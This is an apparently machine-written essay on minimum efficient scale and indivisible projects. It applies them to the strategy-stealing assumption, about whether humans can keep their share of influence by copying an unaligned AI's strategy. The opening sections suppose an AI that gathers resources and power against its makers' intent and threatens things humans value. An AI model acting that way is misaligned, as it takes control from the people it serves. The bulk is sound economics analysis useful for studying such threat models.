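# Minimum efficient scale and indivisible projects as barriers to copying a larger rival's strategy

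## The claim that a strategy can be copied at any size

Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a producer's cost per unit is at or near its lowest. An indivisible project is one that a buyer cannot buy in part, such as a bridge. Both set a minimum size for some strategies, so they affect whether a smaller party can keep its share by copying a larger one's strategy on a scale that matches its means. This question arises wherever unequal parties compete, whether they are firms, states or, in recent writing about artificial intelligence, people and machines.

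Suppose a group has $500 million to spend, 1% of its rival's $50 billion. If the rival puts $20 billion into company shares, the group can put $200 million into the same shares and collect 1% of what the rival collects. This is proportional influence, meaning that a group's share of the outcome equals its share of the resources. Now suppose the rival instead puts the $20 billion into its largest project, a rail tunnel under a strait, and collects the fares. The group's $200 million would pay for a hundredth of a tunnel, which would earn no fares, so the group has to get what the tunnel provides some other way or go without.

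### The strategy-stealing assumption

In AI safety, the hopeful answer is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a 2019 post of that name by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He was concerned about unaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and gathers resources and power to achieve them. Christiano claims that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money in the bank. People need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they will want from the far future.

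The assumption that a strategy can be copied at any size supports an argument that humans can keep their share of influence. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1%, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. All hundred parties are then the same size and follow the same strategy, and nothing favours one over another, so each can expect a hundredth of the influence in the end. The 99 human groups therefore end up with 99% on average, without needing to be cleverer than the AI or better at predicting the future.

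The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games. In some games, the player who moves second provably has no guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any harmless move and then follow that strategy too, so both would win, which is impossible. Christiano's parties do not take turns or steal anything, so only the appeal to symmetry carries over.

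Christiano meant the assumption as something to grant for the sake of argument, as in "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI design leads to an acceptable outcome". He explained this after Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, complained in the comments that the word "assumption" made a research goal sound like a settled premise. Christiano agreed that the work of making the assumption hold needed a better name. Most of the ways he listed that it could fail are unrelated to size. For instance, an AI may be easier to build for goals that are easy to check, or it may threaten to destroy things that humans value and it does not.

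### Taylor's theorem

The symmetry argument goes back to a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In the game, every player chooses an action from the same menu, and the players then divide a fixed prize into shares that are zero or more and add up to one. The division may depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on everyone's actions and not on who the player is. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions by a joint plan, which may leave some choices to chance.

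Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one, and knows the plan that the remaining players follow. Taylor proved that the coalition then has a plan that brings it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof makes the imitation argument exact. The large coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each with as many members as the opposing side, and any players left over do as they please. Each group draws independently from the opponents' plan. By symmetry, the opponents and each group expect the same share. Since k equal shares cannot add up to more than the whole prize, the opponents get at most 1/k of it on average and the large coalition gets the rest. With k = 100, this is the case of 99 human groups and one AI.

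So the theorem guarantees a majority at most its proportional share. The guarantee is smaller when the larger coalition doesn't divide evenly into groups of the rival's size. A coalition with 66% of the players faces a rival with 34%, and 34 goes into 66 only once, so the theorem guarantees the coalition half of the prize. Adding one percentage point to the coalition, for a split of 67 to 33, raises the guarantee to two thirds.

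A five-player game shows that a better proof would not close this gap. Each player names red or blue. Everyone who named the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who named the less common colour split the takings. Two of the players agree to name different colours. If the other three all name the same colour, the pair gains three dollars. If the three split two and one, which is the best they can do, the pair still gains fifty cents. If the payments are converted into shares of a fixed prize, the three, who are 60% of the players, never get more than 50% of it. Two of them can copy the pair, but the third has no partner, so the third always ends up with the more common colour and pays a dollar. Comments beneath Taylor's post extend the result to games in which a coalition of nearly two thirds can get no more than half.

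The model also makes copying look easier than it is, as Taylor acknowledged. In the game, an action is the same whoever performs it, but in practice its benefit depends on the situation of whoever takes it. For example, a shipping company gains by buying the land next to its own port, but an imitator who buys land next to that same port does not get the same benefit. Taylor therefore suggested reading the actions as general methods for turning one's own situation into a plan, but left open how anyone would work out such a method by watching a rival.

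### Why a small party cannot run the argument backwards

In all of this the larger party copies the smaller. Each of 99 players can carry out one player's action, but a single player cannot carry out the 99 actions in a plan for 99 players. Christiano's wording has the same limit, since it matches the AI with a group of similar size. Neither argument shows that the group with $500 million can copy a rival a hundred times richer.

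Taylor also showed how badly a minority can do even when the rules treat all players alike. Each player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number split the prize evenly. A coalition of just over half the players secretly picks a number at random, and all its members name it. That number always wins, and each outsider has only a one in a hundred chance of having named it. Even if outsiders make up 49% of the players, together they can expect less than 1% of the prize. A longer list of numbers would reduce their expected share further.

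The majority's advantage in that game depends largely on secrecy. If the outsiders learned the number in time, they would name it too and collect their 49%. Taylor thought it implausible that a large coalition could keep such a secret from a small one, because spying on a large group seems easier than spying on a small group. Even without secrecy, the rules impose a minimum size. A number wins only if more players name it than any other, so a minority facing a united majority can never make its own number win and can only join the majority's choice. The game is invented, and it proves only that no general guarantee for minorities exists. How a particular minority fares depends on what it is trying to copy, and analyzing that requires some terms from the economics of production.

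### Words for size

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm produces. A baker's rent is fixed because she pays the same amount whether she sells ten loaves a day or a thousand. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover after spending the money. The rent is mostly not sunk, because the baker can end the lease if she gives up, and she can sell the oven second-hand. The sign with her name on it is a fixed cost that is also sunk, because nobody will buy it.

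A newcomer copying an established rival's strategy must still pay the sunk costs that the rival has already paid. *Background Information on Sunk Costs*, an appendix to Canada's merger guidelines, explains that the established firm may do best by keeping its output high, which holds prices below the newcomer's full costs but still recovers part of what the established firm has sunk. Where economies of scale are large, a newcomer big enough to be efficient also adds enough output to push down the market price. A newcomer that foresees this may stay out even if it has the money to enter.

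Increasing returns to scale exist when doubling all inputs more than doubles output. The Open University teaches the idea with oil tankers and very large lorries, which carry goods more cheaply per unit than small ones because their capacity grows faster than the materials needed to build and run them. Specialisation has a similar effect, since a kitchen with eight cooks can keep one on sauces all evening, while a cook working alone loses time with every change of task.

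Unit costs usually stop falling once output is large enough. Eastern Illinois University's *Minimum Efficient Scale*, a teaching slide, defines the minimum efficient scale as the output at which economies of scale run out and the long-run average cost curve becomes level. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Minimum Efficient Plant Size*, written for utility regulators, defines it more loosely as the smallest plant that can operate relatively close to the minimum average cost of a larger one. The looser definition is more useful because a cost curve may flatten so gradually that no one can tell where it becomes level. A producer below this scale can stay in business at a higher unit cost, as when a village baker fills only a third of her oven and spends more to make each loaf than the factory in town does.

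Minimum viable size is a harsher limit. It is the smallest outlay at which a project yields anything. Where the water lies thirty metres down, a well of twenty-nine metres is dry but costs nearly as much as one that reaches water. Digging past thirty metres may bring more water, so a well can be useful at a range of sizes above the minimum. An indivisible project has no such range. Half the price of an airline ticket does not take a passenger half the way, and one and a half times the price still buys one flight. Economists call the price of the whole ticket the lump. The term "minimum size" can cover both efficient scale and viable size where the difference between a costly project and a useless one does not matter. Where it does matter, the difference is large, because a group that falls short of the efficient scale loses part of its share, while a group that falls short of the viable size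 loses everything the project would have brought.

### A small group, and a majority in small lots

A party can be too small for a strategy in two ways. The first is that everything it owns adds up to less than the project requires, as with the group that wants a tunnel. Rearranging its own resources won't help such a group. It can seek resources from others, wait for the project to become cheaper, or stake what it has on a gamble with a small chance of reaching the needed size.

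The other case is a large majority whose resources are split into holdings too small to act with. In Christiano's example humans hold 99% of everything, which is enough in total, but it is divided among billions of households, many millions of firms and some two hundred states, few of which own anything like 1% of the world. If the AI's strategy needs all of its 1% in one place, humans can imitate it only after they have pooled their holdings into blocks of that size. Christiano counted this among the ways the assumption could fail. Simple goals are easier to coordinate around than complicated ones, and humans may not manage to form 99 coalitions that each act as well as a single AI.

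Suppose that only nine of the 99 coalitions form, that each plays the AI's strategy as well as the AI does, and that other humans' resources count for nothing. Ten equal parties then divide the influence, and the nine human coalitions get 90% of it. If only one coalition formed, it would split the influence evenly with the AI, and if none did, the AI would get all of it. Even on these severe assumptions, then, the majority keeps most of the influence as long as a handful of coalitions form. But the people outside the nine coalitions, who held 90% of the world's resources, end up with no influence, and most of what they lost goes to other humans. Each of them was in effect a small group facing a large rival, so partly solving the majority's problem still leaves them with the small group's problem.

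Whether coalitions of the right size form depends on the cost of coordinating their members. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai observed that this cost rises faster than the number of people involved. Companies grow to spread fixed costs and gain other advantages of size, but they tend to stop growing once coordination costs outweigh those advantages. Dai argued that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the work of people in general, would remove most of the coordination costs. A company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to its chief executive, would have almost no internal conflicts of interest and could grow much larger than companies can now. He thought some countries might even nationalise their productive resources and put them under one such system to outcompete countries that would not.

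Dai offered no measurements, and the friction he describes may have sources other than conflicting interests. If he is right, a party will need to be larger to keep up, which would hurt the small group but could help or hurt the scattered majority. Dai's loyal copies are aligned AI, so a human coalition could use them as readily as anyone else once its members agreed on whom the copies should obey.

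## How fixed costs and lumps shrink a small share

If two holders of resources, one with 90 units and the other with 10, spend everything on the same strategy and every unit yields the same output, the small holder produces 10% of the total. Its influence stays proportional to its resources. This is true even of a poor strategy that yields half a unit of output per unit spent, because the yield is the same for both holders. The small holder's share shrinks only when the yield per unit depends on the holder's size.

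### A cost that everyone pays in full

Suppose anyone who uses the strategy must first pay a fixed cost F, and each unit spent after that yields one unit of output. A holder with x units to spend then produces max(0, x − F), which is x − F, or nothing if x is smaller than F.

With F = 5, the large holder produces 85 and the small one produces 5, which is 5.6% of the total output of 90. Both paid the same fixed cost, which was half of what the small holder had and an eighteenth of what the large one had. With F = 10, the small holder spends everything on getting started and produces nothing, while its rival still produces 80.

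For any fixed cost F up to 10, the small holder's share is (10 − F)/(100 − 2F). A fixed cost of 1 lowers the share from 10% to 9.2%, and a fixed cost of 8 lowers it to 2.4%. Each additional unit of fixed cost lowers the share by more than the one before, from 0.8 percentage points for the first unit to 1.2 for the tenth.

The penalty depends on how little a holder has relative to F, which a percentage share does not reveal. If both holders had ten times as much, 900 and 100 units, and F were still 5, the small holder would produce 95 of 990 units, or 9.6%. The penalty also depends on how large the rivals are. If the original 90 units were instead split among nine holders with 10 units each, and F were 5, all ten holders would produce 5 units and each would have 10% of the output. The fixed cost would halve their total output without changing anyone's share. Fixed costs likewise preserve the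 symmetry between Christiano's hundred equal parties, as long as each can cover them.

### Projects that come only whole

Now suppose the strategy is to buy indivisible projects of size L, every project yields the same, and leftover money is worthless. The holders of 90 and 10 units then do as follows.

| Size of the lump | Lumps bought by the holder of 90 | Lumps bought by the holder of 10 | Left over (large, small) | Small holder's share of lumps |
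|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 0, 0 | 10% |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 0, 4 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 11 | 1 | 2, 2 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0, 0 | 10% |
| 12 | 7 | 0 | 6, 10 | 0% |

Lumps of 8 leave each holder with 2 units it cannot use, which is about 2% of the large holder's resources and 20% of the small one's. The small holder cannot buy even one lump of 12.

A holder with enough resources for n whole lumps of size L, where n is at least one, wastes less than 1/(n + 1) of those resources. The wasted fraction is r/(nL + r), where r is the remainder, and it grows with r, which is always less than L. A holder with enough for eleven lumps therefore wastes less than a twelfth of its resources, whatever the size of the lump, while a holder with enough for only one may waste almost half. For a holder with enough for a hundred, indivisibility hardly matters.

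A small holder's share falls steadily as a fixed cost grows, but it can rise or fall as lumps get larger. Lumps of 6 are worse for the holder of 10 than lumps of 8, because it can buy only one of either size and the lump of 6 leaves 4 unspent instead of 2. A small holder can even gain. If the split is 85 to 15 and each lump costs 15, the large holder buys five and the small one buys one, which raises the small one's share from 15% to 16.7%. These gains end once a lump costs more than the small holder owns, since it can then buy none.

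Lumps usually do less harm than they would if leftover money were worthless, because a holder who cannot buy the project can buy something else. Suppose lumps of 12 yield 1.5 units of output per unit spent, and ordinary company shares, which anyone can buy in any amount, yield 1. The large holder gets 126 from seven lumps and 6 from its remainder, 132 in all. The small holder puts everything into shares and gets 10, which is 7% of the combined output instead of nothing. If the lumps yielded 10 per unit, it would end up with 1.2%. The small holder's loss from being excluded therefore depends on how far the project outperforms the best thing it can still buy.

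### Paying more, and getting nothing

A producer below the minimum efficient scale faces a graded penalty. If the holder of 10 units needs 20% more resources per unit of output than the holder of 90, its share is 8.5%. If it needs twice as much, its share is 5.3%. No increase reduces the share to zero. Below the minimum viable size, however, a holder gets nothing, whether it is just short of the threshold or far below it. The formula max(0, x − F) covers both cases, since the penalty is graded above F and total below it.

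The U.S. Department of Justice's 1992 merger guidelines, since replaced, distinguished minimum efficient scale from minimum viable scale, the smallest scale at which average costs equal the pre-merger price. A firm below minimum viable scale can still make the product, but it loses money at that price.

That definition makes viability depend on the price, which rivals can influence. Suppose two firms each have a fixed cost of $60 a day, spend another $2 on each chair they make, and sell chairs for $5. Each earns $3 per chair towards the fixed cost, so it breaks even at 20 chairs a day. A workshop that makes 30 chairs a day has an average cost of $4 and a profit of $30, while a rival that makes 300 has an average cost of $2.20 and a profit of $840. The workshop sells 9% of the chairs but earns only 3.4% of the profit, so its small scale reduces its profit without eliminating it. If the rival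 then pushes the price down to $4 and both firms' costs stay the same, the break-even point rises to 30 chairs. The workshop earns nothing, while the rival still makes $540 a day. Any further fall in price means a loss for the workshop.

The Department used viable scale to judge whether newcomers would enter and reverse the price rise that a merger might cause. It considered entry unlikely if the viable scale was larger than the sales a newcomer could expect to win. Some of those sales could come from the output that the merged firms hold back to raise the price, which the Department typically put at 5% of the market. A newcomer that needed 8% to break even would have to find the other 3% in market growth or among its rivals' customers. According to the guidelines, high fixed costs (especially sunk ones), high unit costs at low output, and a long wait before customers fill the plant all make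 the viable scale larger. Sunk costs matter because an investor must expect enough profit from success to make up for the chance of losing them.

### How a small gap in returns compounds

A holder who cannot buy the best projects often earns a slightly lower return every year. Suppose the holder of 10% earns 5% a year, the holder of 90% earns 7%, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years the small holder's 10 units have grown to 43.2 and the large holder's 90 to 685.1. The small holder is more than four times as rich as before, but its share has fallen to 5.9%, roughly the same drop that a fixed cost of 5 causes immediately. After 60 years the share is 3.5%, and after 100 years it is 1.7%.

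*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the process with two investment firms that start with $50 each. One doubles its money every year and the other triples it. The slower firm has 12% of the combined money after five years and under 2% after ten. If the difference in growth rates is permanent, the faster firm eventually holds nearly all the money, however small that difference is.

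Whether the gap lasts depends on its cause. Suppose both holders can earn 7% but each must pay a fixed cost of 0.2 units every year, such as the cost of a team of analysts. In the first year the small holder's wealth grows by 5% and the large one's by 6.8%. As the small holder grows, the fixed cost takes up less and less of its wealth, so its share is 7.9% after 30 years and never falls below about 7.6%. If the cost instead rises by 7% a year, as fast as the investments themselves, it takes up a growing part of the small holder's wealth. The small holder's share is then 4.9% after 30 years, and its money runs out in the 54th year.

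University endowments offer some evidence on the size of such gaps, since many of them, small and large, invest for similar purposes. The economist Thomas Piketty compared their average returns between 1990 and 2010, according to CLU CERF, an economics centre at a Californian university. The largest funds earned 10% a year, those between $500 million and $1 billion earned 8%, and those below $100 million earned 6%. Piketty attributed the gap to economies of scale in managing money. Over twenty years, the difference between 10% and 6% would cut a 10% share in half.

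Tuo Chen of Columbia University disputed that explanation after studying endowments from 2000 to 2013. According to Chief Investment Officer's *The Yale (and Harvard, Stanford, MIT…) Model*, Chen argued that bigger endowments earned more as compensation for risk, not because they knew more. If so, a small fund could close the gap by taking the same risks, provided it had access to the same investments and could survive a bad decade. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, which covers 657 institutions, reports that funds under $50 million held 8% of their money in alternative strategies, a category that includes private equity, while funds over $5 billion held 51%. This difference fits Chen's explanation and Piketty's equally well, because the figures do not show whether small funds avoid such investments or cannot get into them.

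The gap also varies. In the fiscal year ending June 2025, only 1.3 percentage points separated the best-performing size class from the worst, which NACUBO and Commonfund attribute to good results across all kinds of assets. If a gap that size ran against the small holder for 30 years, it would still reduce a 10% share to about 7%.

Studies disagree about whether returns keep rising with wealth among the very richest. *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021) finds that returns rise steadily with wealth among British households, and that the same pattern fits the billionaires on the *Forbes* list. *Who is in equilibrium?* (2024), which uses the *Forbes* lists from 1996 to 2015, finds a correlation of −0.07 between a billionaire's starting wealth and later returns. People leave the list when their wealth drops below $1 billion, and a bad year is most likely to remove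 the poorest billionaires. This makes the poorer ones who remain look more successful, which could hide a mild advantage of size. But we would also expect a correlation near zero if all billionaires are far above the minimum efficient scale for investing. In that case, we can infer little from it about people with a thousandth of their wealth.

Economists also disagree about how much such differences matter for overall inequality. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) cites evidence from Norway that the wealthy earn higher returns, and a study by Xavier in which unequal returns are critical to explaining American wealth inequality. It also cites Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, who attribute the rise in that inequality to changes in tax progressivity.

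### A majority in ten thousand lots

The same arithmetic can favour a small party when the larger share is split among many holders. Suppose one actor holds 1% of the world's resources, 10,000 people hold the other 99% in equal lots, and a project requires 0.5%. The single actor can run two projects. Each of the 10,000 people holds 0.0099%, about a fiftieth of what one project requires, so none of them can run one alone, although their combined resources would be enough for 198.

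*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* avoids this problem by starting with a single owner, a hedge fund that has $900,000 left after losing $100,000 to a competitor and can split it into nine funds of the competitor's size. The 10,000 people would instead have to combine their resources, for example by forming coalitions of 51. They could form 196 coalitions, with four people left over, and the single actor would then run 2 of the 198 projects, almost exactly its 1% share.

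How urgently the majority needs a coalition depends on the gap between the project's return and the return on small lots. Suppose the project can absorb any number of whole lumps, its price rises with the world's wealth, and small lots earn 5% a year. If no coalition ever forms, the single actor needs about 244 years to go from 1% of the world's resources to half when the project earns 7% a year, and about 34 years when it earns 20%. If the project earns 7% but its price never rises, each of the 10,000 people can afford a lump after about 80 years, when the single actor still has less than 5% of the world's resources.

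### Why lumps average out in large totals

Indivisible goods constrain large groups less than single buyers. In a province of 1,000 villages that each need at most one well, a village can usefully spend either nothing or the full price of a well. The province can buy any whole number of wells from 0 to 1,000, so its spending still changes in steps of one well, but each step is only a thousandth of the range. If the province has money for 300.4 wells, it digs 300 and has 0.4 of a well's price left over, about 0.13% of its budget.

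The general result is the Shapley-Folkman lemma, named after the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman. If a group could reach a total when all its members can buy fractions of goods, it can reach the same total with nearly all members making whole choices. The number of exceptions is at most the number of different goods, no matter how many members the group has. With wells as the only good, at most one village in the province would need a fraction of a well, whether there are a thousand villages or a million.

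The economist Ross Starr first published the lemma in 1969, in a study of whether markets can balance when buyers dislike mixtures. For example, a zookeeper may have the money for a lion or an eagle and like both equally, but have no use for half of each. The standard proofs that some set of prices makes supply equal demand assumed that buyers accept mixtures. Starr showed that buyers who don't accept them upset the balance very little in a large economy. If a thousand such zoos are buying and the market has 500 lions and 500 eagles, half the zoos can buy lions and half can buy eagles. Nobody has to assign the animals, because each zoo is equally happy with either one.

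For the averaging to work, some members must be able to take a whole lump. A zoo can pay for its lion, and the province can pay for a well in any village it chooses because it has a single treasury. If a thousand villages each held 30% of the price of a well instead, none could buy one, and the province would have no wells. The lemma would still be true, but it wouldn't help, because no village could choose between zero wells and one, which leaves nothing to average over. The 10,000 people who can each pay for a fiftieth of a project are in the same position. Lumps average out for them only after something has pooled the money of about 51 people, whether a tax, a company that sells shares or a lottery with a project as its prize.

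Even then, the lemma concerns only the total. The province with a single treasury gets almost exactly the number of wells its money can buy, but 700 villages still have no well and depend on villages that do to share the water.

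## Why some projects have no small version

A well has a minimum cost because the water lies thirty metres down. Other projects may have no cheap small version for different reasons, some of which only raise a small buyer's cost per unit. The reason therefore matters to anyone who hopes to copy a rival on a smaller scale.

### Surfaces and volumes

A closed cubic tank with 10-metre sides holds 1,000 cubic metres and takes 600 square metres of steel plate and 120 metres of welding. One with 1-metre sides holds 1 cubic metre and takes 6 square metres of plate and 12 metres of welding, which is ten times as much plate and a hundred times as much welding per cubic metre. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, a survey of where economies of scale come from, Lipsey (2017) adds that a larger tank may need thicker walls, so geometry alone does not determine the cost. If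 the thickness had to grow in proportion to the sides, both tanks would use the same amount of steel per cubic metre. Walls usually need to thicken less than that, so the large tank is still cheaper per cubic metre.

According to Lipsey, a ship's carrying capacity grows roughly with the cube of its length and its cost roughly in proportion to length, while the top speed of an ordinary hull grows with the square root of length. A ship half as long carries an eighth of the cargo, costs half as much and travels at 71% of the speed. Each tonne of capacity costs four times as much, and because the ship is also slower, moving a given amount of cargo per day costs between five and six times as much.

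For quick estimates, engineers use the six-tenths rule, under which the price of a vessel, machine or plant is proportional to its capacity raised to the power 0.6. A plant with a tenth of the capacity then costs about 25% as much to build, or 2.5 times as much per unit of capacity. With a hundredth of the capacity, it costs 6.3 times as much per unit. If the exponent were 1, the cost per unit would be the same at every size, while an exponent of 0 would make the smallest version cost as much as the largest.

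Measured exponents vary widely. Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* gives figures for single items of equipment and calculates 0.64 for an example plant. Lipsey quotes the economist Dudley Jackson, who reports an average of 0.66 for 288 types of equipment, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

| Equipment | Exponent | Price of a version with a tenth of the capacity | Price per unit of capacity, relative to the large version |
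|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial boilers | 0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Six-tenths rule | 0.6 | 25% | 2.5 times |
| Average of 288 types | 0.66 | 22% | 2.2 times |
| Packaged boilers | 0.7 | 20% | 2.0 times |
| Columns with trays | 0.73 | 19% | 1.9 times |

At Jackson's average exponent, doubling the capacity raises the price by 58%. (Lipsey gives the increase as "about two thirds", but that is the exponent.) The spread may matter more to an imitator than the average. A tenth-size version costs only 20% more per unit of capacity when the exponent is 0.92, one standard deviation above the average, but four times as much when it is 0.39, one standard deviation below.

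A plant combines many such items. AIChE's *Scaling Laws in Process Engineering*, written for chemical engineers, recommends splitting the cost into its main components, working out how each one scales, and combining the results. Suppose half of a plant's budget goes to industrial boilers and half to columns with trays. A tenth-size copy costs 25% as much, as the six-tenths rule predicts, but boilers now take 63% of the budget. Their share rises further in still smaller copies because their cost falls more slowly than that of the columns. A cost that does not fall at all, such as engineering drawings, accounts for nearly the whole budget once the copy is small enough.

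These exponents describe the cost of building a plant, but raw materials cost about the same per unit at any size. If equipment makes up 30% of a large plant's unit cost and everything else stays in proportion to output, a plant a tenth of the size has a unit cost about 45% higher, even though its equipment cost per unit is about 2.5 times as high.

Geometry can also make a small version useless. A blast furnace produces heat in proportion to its volume and loses it in proportion to its surface. Suppose a furnace two metres across produces twice as much heat as it loses. A furnace one metre across would produce an eighth as much heat and lose a quarter as much, so it would only just hold its temperature. At half a metre across, it would lose heat twice as fast as it produced it and go cold. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of fuel for a similar reason, because neutrons escape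 through the surface.

Equipment is also indivisible in time. Lipsey and Eaton argued that if a machine that lasts one year cost a tenth as much as one that lasts ten, buyers would get a new machine every year and save the interest on the other nine years' worth. But manufacturers make nearly all equipment last longer than it has to, so cost must rise less than proportionally with durability, at least up to a point. A small buyer therefore has to pay in advance for years of service, including any that it cannot use.

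### Machines that work at different speeds

Suppose a product passes through three kinds of machine, which handle 300, 200 and 500 units a day. The smallest output that runs every machine at full capacity is 3,000 units a day, the lowest common multiple of the three numbers. That takes ten machines of the first kind, fifteen of the second and six of the third.

A smaller factory always has some idle capacity, but often not much, so the lowest common multiple overstates the size at which a factory becomes nearly efficient. If each machine's price is proportional to its capacity, a factory that makes 1,000 units a day spends 6.7% more on machines per unit than one that makes 3,000. At 300 units a day, it spends 33% more. A factory that makes 100 units a day still needs one machine of each kind and spends 3.3 times as much per unit. Growth can also raise spending per unit. A factory that goes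 from 1,000 to 1,100 units a day needs two more machines, and its excess over the 3,000-unit factory rises from 6.7% to 18%.

The nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage described a real workshop that shaped pieces of steel, in a chapter HackerNoon reprints as *On the Causes and Consequences of Large Factories*. One man could punch out as many flat pieces as two men could slit and three could bend. If the workshop expanded, it would do better with twelve or eighteen presses than with any number that was not a multiple of six. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, Babbage concluded that a factory produces at greater cost if its workforce is not a direct multiple of the best number, though he admitted that no factory could follow this principle rigidly.

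Lipsey objects that the lowest-common-multiple rule takes the capacity of each machine as given. If manufacturers can make all three machines in any size above a minimum, the factory can order machines with matching capacities, and only the machine with the largest minimum constrains it. With minimums of 40, 60 and 120 units a day, a factory can make 120 units a day with no idle capacity. To make fewer, it must leave the largest machine idle part of the time or do that step with less specialised tools at a higher cost. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, are a modern example of equipment with a large minimum size.

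### Workers who do one thing

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* repeats Adam Smith's observation that a boy who had made nothing but nails all his life could make them twice as fast as a first-rate blacksmith who made them only occasionally. A village smith can't profit from employing such a boy, because the village doesn't buy enough nails to keep him busy. Adam Smith also noted that workers lose time moving between tasks and that people invent machines for narrow tasks. He counted about eighteen operations in making a pin, each done by a different worker in some factories.

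*A Note on Indivisibilities, Specialization, and Economies of Scale* (Edwards and Starr, 1987) points out that it is not obvious why specialisation should require a large workforce. Suppose a carpenter who makes whole chairs makes 10 a week, while a pair who specialise in seats and frames make 24 between them, or 12 each. If labour were perfectly divisible, a lone carpenter could be half a seat specialist and half a frame specialist, and would also make 12. He falls short only if half of a worker's attention achieves less than half as much, if he loses time switching tasks, or if training takes just as long for a skill he will use half the time.

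The time lost to switching is the easiest loss to reduce. If changing tools takes an hour and the carpenter does it twice a day, he loses two hours a day, but if he makes seats one week and frames the next, he loses an hour a week. Training time is harder to reduce. Suppose each of the eighteen pin-making operations took a year to learn. One person who learned them all would train for eighteen years to do one person's work, while eighteen people who learned one each would train for the same total time and do eighteen people's work.

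Specialisation sets a minimum number of people for a project. Pin-making needs about eighteen, which even a poor group could assemble, but a project that needs several hundred kinds of expertise is out of reach for many more groups.

### Designs and other ideas

A design costs the same whether a factory uses it once or a million times, so its cost has an exponent of zero in the six-tenths rule's formula. A company that makes a tenth as many products from a design as its rival therefore pays ten times as much per product for it.

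Paul Romer built his 1990 theory of economic growth on the fact that a company can reuse a design without paying for it again. The company can double its output by building an identical second factory. If it also improves the design, its output more than doubles, so production as a whole has increasing returns to scale.

Lipsey applies the same reasoning to a new drug. Once one plant has reached its best size, adding identical plants does not make manufacturing cheaper, but it does spread the cost of the research. Suppose the research costs $600 million and each plant makes 100 million doses over its life at $2 each. A dose costs $8 with one plant, $2.60 with ten and $2.06 with a hundred. The cost per dose keeps falling as plants are added, so the company has no minimum efficient scale in the strict sense, although the gain is small beyond a few dozen plants. Restaurant and hotel chains benefit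 in the same way from advertising and central purchasing.

Spending more on development usually buys a better product, so how much a newcomer must spend depends partly on how good its rivals' products are. One example is spending on the experiments that AI developers do before the final training run, which produces the released model.

Any number of companies can use the same design at once, which isn't true of a steel tank. A small imitator that can learn the design from a publication, or by taking the product apart, avoids much of the cost of developing it. If the rival has a patent or keeps the design secret, the imitator must pay for a licence or do the research itself.

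### Spares and weak links

Chance events are more predictable in large numbers, which Lipsey counts as another source of economies of scale. An insurer with many customers is less likely to pay out more than it collects in a given year, and a large shop needs less stock in reserve for each sale it makes.

A small factory needs proportionally more spare machines than a large one. Suppose each machine is out of order one day in ten, independently of the others, and the owner wants enough working machines on at least 99 days out of 100. A workshop that needs one working machine must own two. A factory that needs ten must own 14, and a factory that needs a hundred must own 120. Spares add 100% to the workshop's spending on machines but only 20% to the largest factory's. This advantage disappears if machines fail together, as they do in a power cut.

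A small outlay lowers a project's chance of success much more when the project has many parts that must all work. Lipsey describes an example by the economist Kenneth Carlaw. In each of three periods, a part has an even chance of suffering a damaging stress, and its designer can build it to survive none, one, two or three of these. The chance that a single part lasts all three periods is 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% or 100%, respectively. For a device that needs two such parts, the chances are 1.6%, 25%, 77% and 100%.

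If Carlaw's example is extended to a device with ten parts, the chance that the device works rises with each level of protection from practically zero to 0.1%, 26% and then 100%. If each added level costs the same, a builder who can afford a third of the full protection gets almost nothing for the money, and one who can afford two thirds gets a device that fails about three times out of four. Although protection can be bought in small steps, a small buyer is nearly as badly off as with a project that can only be bought whole.

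### The dispute over indivisibility

Many economists in the twentieth century held that all economies of scale come from indivisible inputs. HET Website's *Returns to Scale* lists Nicholas Kaldor and Abba Lerner among those who attributed the gains from specialisation to indivisible inputs. Joe Bain's encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale* argues that a larger plant would have no advantage if every input were infinitely divisible. A thousandth of a steelworks, with a thousandth of its furnaces, workers and managers, could then make a thousandth of the steel at the same cost per tonne.

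According to Kenneth Buckley's *On Rosenbluth's "Concentration in Canadian Manufacturing Industries"* (1959), George Stigler's 1946 textbook treated it as a tautology to say that small-scale production is inefficient because inputs are indivisible. Stigler defined an indivisible input as one that is not equally efficient in all sizes. By that definition, saying that a small furnace is inefficient because furnaces are indivisible only repeats that small furnaces are inefficient, which gives a small producer no information.

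Edward Chamberlin disputed this view in *Proportionality, Divisibility and Economies of Scale* (1948), arguing that a producer's efficiency depends on the total amount of its inputs, even when it can buy them in any quantity. Lipsey's example of a horse pasture shows how this can happen. If each horse needs one square unit of land, a square field for a hundred horses takes 40 units of fence, while a field for one horse takes 4. The single horse therefore needs ten times as much fence per horse, even though its owner can buy fencing and land in any amount.

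Stigler's 1952 edition used a new definition of an indivisible input, which followed Chamberlin's argument, but the older definition stayed in use. When Buckley and Gideon Rosenbluth argued in 1959 about the concentration of Canadian industry, Buckley used the definition from the 1946 edition and Rosenbluth used the one from the 1952 edition, as Rosenbluth's *A Comment* (1959) explains.

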